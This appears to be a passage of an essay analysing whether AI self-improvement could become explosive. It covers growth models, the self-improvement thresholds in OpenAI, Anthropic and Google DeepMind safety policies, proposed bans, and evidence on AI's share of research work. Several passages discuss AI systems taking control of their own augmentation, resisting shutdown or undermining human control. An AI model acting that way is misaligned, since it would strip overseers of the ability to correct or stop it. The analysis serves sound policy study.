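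Thorstad adds that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. Steady growth of 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply anything by a thousand, and even doubling every two years takes twenty. In Bostrom's example of an explosion, a thousandfold increase takes under eighteen months. Thorstad traces part of that example to a misreading of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The effort behind those doublings rose enormously, but Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort could produce them, which would mean that the work was getting easier.

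AI researchers don't generally find the claim as extraordinary as Thorstad does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They typically gave it a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, similar to the answers in earlier surveys since 2016. Across several related questions, though, the median respondent didn't expect an explosion overall. These are only opinions, but they make it hard to dismiss the idea just by putting the burden of proof on its defenders.

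### A test that uses one number

Improvements getting harder isn't enough to prevent an explosion. What matters is whether they get harder faster than the supply of researchers grows.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software and run on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that anyone has ever put in. Each new doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. But there are twice as many researchers to supply it, so it takes

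2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is more than 1, the doublings get shorter, and if r is less than 1, they get longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 years | About 18,000 years | Never happens |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1,023 years | Never happens |
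| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

Under these assumptions, φ in the general growth equation equals 2 − 1/r, so r = 2 gives the same curve shape as the earlier example, where φ was 1.5.

If r is 2, growth is explosive even though each doubling takes 41 per cent more effort than the one before and research productivity falls indefinitely, as Hanson and Thorstad expect.

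Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that economists use for the same contest:

A' = δL^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, A' is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the researchers are AI systems on fixed hardware, L rises in proportion to A, and the total exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. Without duplication, λ is 1 and r is 1/β.

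This changes what Thorstad's best example implies. He reports that research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so transistor counts kept doubling only because research effort also rose about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. In the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, an r of roughly 5. (Strictly, r uses cumulative effort, but that grows at about the same rate as yearly effort when growth is steady.) The standard example of ideas getting harder to find would therefore have easily passed the test for an explosion if transistors could have designed chips.

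The numbers for AI software are much less clear. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, cite estimates by Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 for different kinds of software, and a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the table, ten doublings take 18,000 years at the low end of that last range and two and a half years at the high end. Davidson and colleagues conclude that there is about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would be enough to make progress accelerate, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. That seems fair, because the data are very weak evidence either way.

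Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too. Researchers estimate r from past work, and r could fall as the software approaches the best possible. But an explosion only needs r to stay above 1 while it lasts. Ord points out that a curve heading for infinity may describe growth only briefly but still cover a huge range of capability. With r at 2, ten doublings take 3.3 years, even if r collapses afterwards.

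### More researchers, faster ones or cleverer ones

In these models, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but leaves their ability unchanged. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than adding researchers.

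*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) argued that the difference between speed and intelligence is easy to miss. If a virtual society of software minds runs on computers that keep getting faster, and everything in its world speeds up equally, including the clocks, the inhabitants notice nothing. Outsiders see the society speed up until they can't follow it. Eventually, they may not be able to tell it from noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code. Speed could therefore explode with perhaps nobody, inside or outside, ever seeing intelligence do the same.

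Chalmers replied that the inhabitants could probably compare themselves with something that hadn't sped up. He also doubted that the distinction would matter much in practice. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if none of its thoughts were cleverer than ours.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh repeated Vinge's point about a fast-thinking dog in 2016, and added that there may be nothing special about human-level intelligence as a starting point for runaway improvement. He is right about the dog, but the systems in the r model can already do AI research, so running them faster gets more useful research done. Still, some later problem may need a better mind, and a million competent researchers could all get stuck on it.

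Another objection is that better inputs bring disappointing gains in ability. A January 2018 post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, uses chess as an example. Over more than thirty years, computers and algorithms improved exponentially, but Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose only linearly. If designing AI is similar, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. Thorstad finds the same pattern in Go, protein folding and weather prediction. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

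The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another should have odds of 10 to 1 against them, and at 800 points the odds are 100 to 1, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had anticipated this problem, noting that any measure of intelligence for which his argument works can be rescaled into one for which it fails. The useful measure is how much research the system gets done, which a chess program's Elo rating doesn't capture.

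Still, Davidson and colleagues accept much of the point. They estimate that software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times, before it hit physical limits. But they equate a thousandfold improvement with only one jump in capability as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, so a ten-trillionfold improvement would amount to about four such jumps.

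A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the first thousandfold jump takes 6.3 years, the second takes two years, the third takes seven and a half months and the fourth takes about ten weeks. Capability rises by the same amount with each jump, but the jumps come faster. The sublinear returns that Thorstad describes make the explosion smaller but don't necessarily prevent it.

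Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a connection between that ability and others that people care about. The connection could fail, because a system might become extremely good at writing AI software without becoming much better at curing diseases or making peace. Chalmers thought such a system would at least be good at building other systems that could do those things. This is plausible for curing diseases, where the builders of those systems can test the results.

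### Experiments, factories and institutions

Max More expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. In the 1998 discussion, he accepted that people would build human-level AI, but doubted that it would quickly become superhuman in any deep sense. He observed that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't made themselves smarter. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slow. Companies had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible, because they first had to reorganise their work.

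More's points about money and institutions work better as predictions about the economy than about AI research, because a company can improve its own AI without first persuading the rest of the world to reorganise. But the need for experiments affects the research itself, and it has become the main subject of dispute since 2025.

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory could have a million AI researchers queuing for the same computers. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers, without adding chips, multiplies useful research by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of the software then takes

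2^(1/r − s)

times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/s. If s is a half, r has to be above 2. If s is 0, so that extra researchers add nothing, progress slows down however large r is.

There are reasons to think s isn't close to 0. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer of them. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and the only way to find out is to train a large one. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 refers to cognitive work alone, so it should already allow for some of this. But AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the past what either would have achieved without the other.

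This is probably the best reason to agree with *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI that Cunningham quotes. Ho and Whitfill wanted to test whether software alone could fit several years of AI progress into one. A company could learn something about s by giving similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and comparing what they find, which would be expensive but would cost much less than guessing wrong.

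Scarce computing power would also matter less if AI could make more of it. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, which they expect AI to automate in this order:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with the earlier loops included | Further room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10 trillion times |
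| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make enough chips | About 75% | 1 million times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs the mines and factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 90% | 100,000 times, or far more with solar power from space |

The later loops are more likely to accelerate but slower to start. An explosion that has to wait for robots to build factories would give people much more warning than one that happens inside a data centre. It would also involve more countries, since chipmaking relies on companies in places such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan.

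Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone can also do so together. Suppose r is 0.8, so on fixed hardware each doubling of the software takes 19 per cent longer than the last. If computing power also grew by 19 per cent during each doubling, the larger number of researchers would exactly make up for the extra difficulty. If computing power grew faster than that, progress would accelerate.

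Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) built a general version of this, which Cunningham also quotes. In their model, research sectors form a network in which a discovery in one speeds up work in others. The model also has an economic loop, where higher output pays for more resources that raise output further. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. AI progress could therefore still be explosive even if software progress alone could not be.

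The economist Charles Jones (2026) is more cautious. He accepts that automating intelligence speeds up growth, but thinks that "weak links", the tasks not yet automated, will hold growth back until the vast majority of them are automated. His claim is about the economy, which has far more of these tasks than a laboratory does, and it fits More's surge quite well.

### How long one round takes

The table of doublings has the same flaw as the simple speed explosion, because it lets the doublings become shorter than the time needed to make a new model. Ord calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that however large the improvement in each round, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time falls towards zero.

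With r at 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as Davidson and colleagues allow for training a model. If every later model also took three months and doubled the software's efficiency once, growth would settle at sixteenfold a year, which is very fast but exponential. If each model brought a larger improvement than the one before, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite.

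Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing AI to a reactor. In the first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If they had all appeared at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k, and Fermi could not have shut the reactor down by hand. In AI, training runs and chip factories slow growth as the delayed neutrons did in the reactor.

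Developers might shorten the delays. Changes they make to a model after its main training take much less than three months, and AI may find quicker ways to do the rest. But Ord expects that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when nobody could shorten the generation time further. The rule about infinity is also mainly of mathematical interest. Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient, and the type of curve would matter little to people living through the next year of sixteenfold growth.

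### What could stop it

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were unrelated to r. He divided defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, and a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or might stop others from building it. AI+ systems might also decide not to build successors, as Salib later argued in more detail.

Chalmers raised active prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the US government wouldn't try it, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Hutter also considered disinclination the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one. Some people reply that a single AI+ that badly wanted to create more intelligent systems would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. Chalmers thought this might be correct if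 that system came first, but that other AI+ systems might be able to block it if it came later.

Ord lists restrictions that governments or companies could impose, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. An AI has not yet crossed the threshold if people can enforce such restrictions on it, or if it can't get the chips it needs. An AI that has crossed it could still fail to take off because it prefers to stay as it is, because a disaster interrupts it, or because its r is too low.

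## How AI companies and lawmakers define and measure the threshold

Companies and governments can restrict self-improving AI only if they can recognize it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each included thresholds for self-improvement in their safety policies, which they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it, so a policy's wording can now have legal consequences. GovAI, an AI governance research group, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that laws in New York and the European Union also build on these policies.

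Suppose a model writes nine-tenths of the code for training its successor, but engineers choose the experiments, review every change before it takes effect, and sometimes reject one. Under the control definition, this model has not crossed the threshold, because people do the planning and can stop it. A test based on fast progress might still count it as having crossed.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This level measures how much a model helps researchers who still decide what to do, so a model whose code people review could qualify. For self-improvement, "High" only requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft to a certain standard, while in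 biology and cybersecurity it also requires safeguards against misuse before release.

The "Critical" level sounds much more like control, because it applies to a model that can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI describes as "fully automated AI R&D". But a model qualifies if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example is the improvement from its model o1 to o3, completed in four weeks.

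Neither condition matches the gloss of fully automated AI research. If the reviewed coder made OpenAI's engineers five times faster, it would reach Critical even though people still ran the research. A system that designed and trained its successors without help would meet neither condition if it were only as good as a competent researcher and worked at the 2024 pace. Yet that system would fully automate AI research, and it would be the clearest case of an intelligence controlling its own augmentation.

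OpenAI would also be late to confirm that the speed condition had been met. At four weeks per generation, it would have trained about three new generations before it could say that the pace had lasted even three months.

When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that OpenAI never defines what good enough means. It also asks how a superhuman research scientist differs from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. Both seem to me fair criticisms of the policy's wording.

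The same rule applies to cybersecurity, where a recent case gives some evidence of what "halt" means in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and began to rewrite the framework. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with new safeguards. The halt therefore covered some of the work and, for Astra, ended within weeks. A Critical finding for self-improvement might lead to a similarly limited halt.

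### Anthropic

Anthropic used to test for ability as well as speed. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research into two levels, according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. A model could reach the lower level without controlling its own augmentation, since entry-level researchers mostly carry out other people's plans.

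In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold in its policy, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy. To cross the new threshold, AI would have to produce two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

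In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments. The test measures how fast progress is, not who makes the decisions, so the reviewed coder would pass it if progress doubled.

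The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's analysis, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't implement the required safeguards in time. The rewritten policy dropped that commitment, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause. Anthropic now relies mainly on published safety goals and on reports that estimate the risk from its models. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, also provides for outside review of those reports.

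### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind separates control from rate more clearly than the other two. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "acceleration level 1" once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

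The reviewed coder could reach the acceleration level but not the automation level, while a slow system that did all the research by itself could reach only the automation level. Of the three companies' thresholds, the automation level is the closest to the control definition.

This threshold still differs from an intelligence controlling its own augmentation in two ways. Managers might still decide which teams exist and what they work on, even if a model could replace any one team. And a system that could do everything would not meet the threshold if it cost ten times as much as the people.

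Google recommends stronger protection against theft for the automation level than for the acceleration level, but says the whole industry would have to adopt it. Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at either level or uses one internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. It doesn't require a safety case for further development, so its engineers could keep training a stronger model by hand while they debated whether the current one was safe to use.

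| Threshold | Control or rate? | Could the reviewed coder reach it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Neither, it measures help to researchers | Yes | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability or rate | Yes, through speed | Halt until safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic, since 2026 | Rate | Yes, if progress doubles | Mainly risk reporting |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate | Yes | Stronger security and a safety case |
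| Google DeepMind, automation | Mostly control | No | Very strong security and a safety case |

None of these thresholds depends on whether people could stop the system. OpenAI puts resisting shutdown and acquiring resources in a separate category, which it is still researching. Google has a separate level for models so stealthy that the company can't rule out their undermining human control. It makes sense to test these abilities separately from research ability, but a model would need both to take control of its own augmentation against its developer's wishes, whereas research ability would be enough if the developer allowed it.

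### The red line and the proposed bans

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covered creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by calling an improved system a successor.

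This is very close to the control definition. It concerns what a system can do, regardless of speed. It is broader in one respect, because it also covers exact copies, which are no more capable than the original. The reviewed coder does not cross the line, since engineers approve its changes and help carry them out.

It is unclear whether "approval" applies to a whole experiment or to each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes an experiment that researchers approved, in which coding agents then rewrote themselves for 80 rounds without anyone approving each change. If approving the experiment is enough, a company could permit years of self-improvement with one approval. If every change needs its own approval, this fairly harmless experiment crossed the threshold in 2025. An engineer who approves changes she can't follow would also meet the requirement without providing much protection.

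In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in Reason magazine that November.

Banning precursors makes sense if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, because a ban on superintelligence alone might come too late to enforce. But the ability to improve AI is a matter of degree, and current models already have some of it. A law that counted any contribution to a better model would cover most of the industry, including AI coders whose work people review. Counting only unaided work would exempt those coders, but the law might then not apply until a system could already improve AI without people.

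Casar's narrower idea has the same problem. In November he said that banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. The reviewed coder arguably builds better AI, because it writes most of the code. So does AlphaEvolve when it finds a faster way to do the calculations that language models depend on. If "builds" instead means building without people, a company could comply by keeping one engineer in a nominal role.

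Lawmakers who wanted to ban loss of control without banning useful programming tools could regulate how people approve changes to AI systems. They could require that people choose the research goals, understand each major change well enough to judge it, and have the power to refuse it. Inspectors would need access to the company to check this. Anthropic points out that developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a state can conceal a missile silo, and that any agreed pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. An outsider can more easily observe a trigger based on the rate of progress, but only after progress has already sped up.

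### How much of Anthropic's work AI does

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Favaro and Clark, gives the most detailed public figures. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The two figures don't fit together very well. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of eight times the 2024 amount of code, an engineer would be writing the other 20 per cent, or 1.6 times as much as in 2024. That is hard to believe when engineers mostly direct and review. Claude's real share is probably higher. At 90 per cent, an engineer would be writing 0.8 times as much as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say that their method misses some of Claude's code, and that the code not attributed to Claude includes files that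 other software generated.

Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

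That caution is justified because people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without. They believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. The tools in the trial were much weaker than those Anthropic's staff use, so it doesn't show that they are slower with AI.

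Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training would become 52 times faster. The models can still be compared because they all started from the same code.

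### Who makes the research decisions

Anthropic gives no figure for the share of decisions made by AI, which is the share that matters for the control definition. The company says people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Two of Anthropic's studies bear on research judgement. In one, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weaker model's performance on its own and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

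The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, which is a step towards planning. But they had about 800 hours, ten times what two people work in an ordinary week. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, the agents were not improving themselves, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

The other study tested smaller decisions. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model beat the person 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

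Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had done badly, so Mythos Preview's score of 64 per cent does not show that it has better judgement than its users. On 127 other moments, where the person's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If Mythos Preview also won 20 per cent of those, about two-thirds of all the researchers' choices would have to be weak for it to match them overall, and the real share is probably lower. The improvement since November is more informative than that score, and it suggests that models can learn research judgement.

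Favaro and Clark accept that the remaining human work may be what matters most, but they reply that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Researchers usually make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at most of that. This is a decent argument that progress will speed up even if people keep making the big decisions, but it isn't evidence that the system controls its own augmentation. Favaro and Clark don't claim that it is, and they write of full autonomy, "We are not there yet".

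### OpenAI's tests and the outside evidence

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below the High level for self-improvement, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra below that level too.

OpenAI tested Astra in five ways:

- The model looked for the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve.
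- It wrote fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- It tried to shorten the training of a small language model on a single chip.
- It had five hours and one chip to improve an existing small model on a chosen benchmark.
- It entered 72 machine learning competitions.

Astra scored 78 per cent on the bugs (32 out of 41). OpenAI says this is higher than its previous model's score but below the score it takes as a sign of High capability. For the small language model, the score is the fraction of training time saved. The best human solution saves 72 per cent, making training 3.6 times faster. OpenAI notes that success here doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a full-size training run.

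People chose the goal in all five tests, so even a perfect score would not establish that a model controls its own augmentation. The tests also don't directly measure the High level, which depends on how much a model helps researchers at work. An assistant that can solve four-fifths of such bugs might already be as valuable to some teams as a mid-career engineer. According to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. His remark is consistent with the system card because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but the gap between those two levels isn't large.

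Outsiders can't easily check whether a model has reached a threshold. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. The same is true of Astra. The non-profit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology and the company Irregular tested its hacking, but OpenAI reports only its own tests of self-improvement. Google DeepMind offers a partial defence of this practice, arguing that nobody outside is likely to put more effort into automating AI research than the company itself. The company therefore probably has the best evidence, including records of how fast its own work is going, but it also has the strongest commercial reason to decide that a threshold is still some way off.

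The best-known independent measure is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a software task can take a human before a model's success rate on it falls to 50%. METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Favaro and Clark write that models' time horizons used to double every seven months and now double roughly every four.

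On this measure, progress is 1.75 times as fast as before, not far from the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. But this is one measure of one kind of work, and companies have also been spending much more on chips, so AI's own contribution could be a small part of the increase. The three models Favaro and Clark use as illustrations show no acceleration. The horizon rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in the first year, doubling about every 2.7 months, and then to 12 hours in the second, doubling every four months. The longer trend rests on many more models, but the example shows how much a measured rate can depend on the starting point.

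### Claims that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". His evidence was mostly about speed. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he expected it to speed up AI research in particular. He also described a feedback loop in which the economic value AI creates funds more data centres.

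Altman called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code with complete autonomy. So by the control definition, the singularity was still in the future on his own account. He also forecast what AI would do in 2026 and robots in 2027, so he wasn't relying on Vinge's unpredictability, despite his reference to an event horizon. He seems to have meant that acceleration had started and would not reverse. That may well be right, but by such a loose definition, the singularity could also be dated to the first computer-designed chip.

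The Silicon Valley leaders in Kahn's article think that AI already drives change faster than people can follow, a criterion closer to Kurzweil's. Their claim could be true even if engineers made every important decision about AI, as long as they decided quickly.

OpenAI introduced its new model in September 2026 by declaring the start of an "AGI era," as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A system could have that breadth of ability without being able to redesign itself. On the same day, OpenAI reported that Astra was below both of the company's levels for self-improvement. Axios also reports that this was the first time OpenAI had given other models a significant role in supervising a model's training. AI is therefore taking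 over parts of the process that produces its successors, though people decided to use it that way.

Anthropic's claim in May 2026 that there were "early signs" of AI building itself, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), comes closest to the control definition. The signs were that AI was helping to speed up AI research, which is Clark's prosaic version of recursive self-improvement. They would be signs of control only if models were also taking over the choice of what to research. The best public evidence of that is still the rise from 51 to 64 per cent, measured on moments when a person had already gone wrong.
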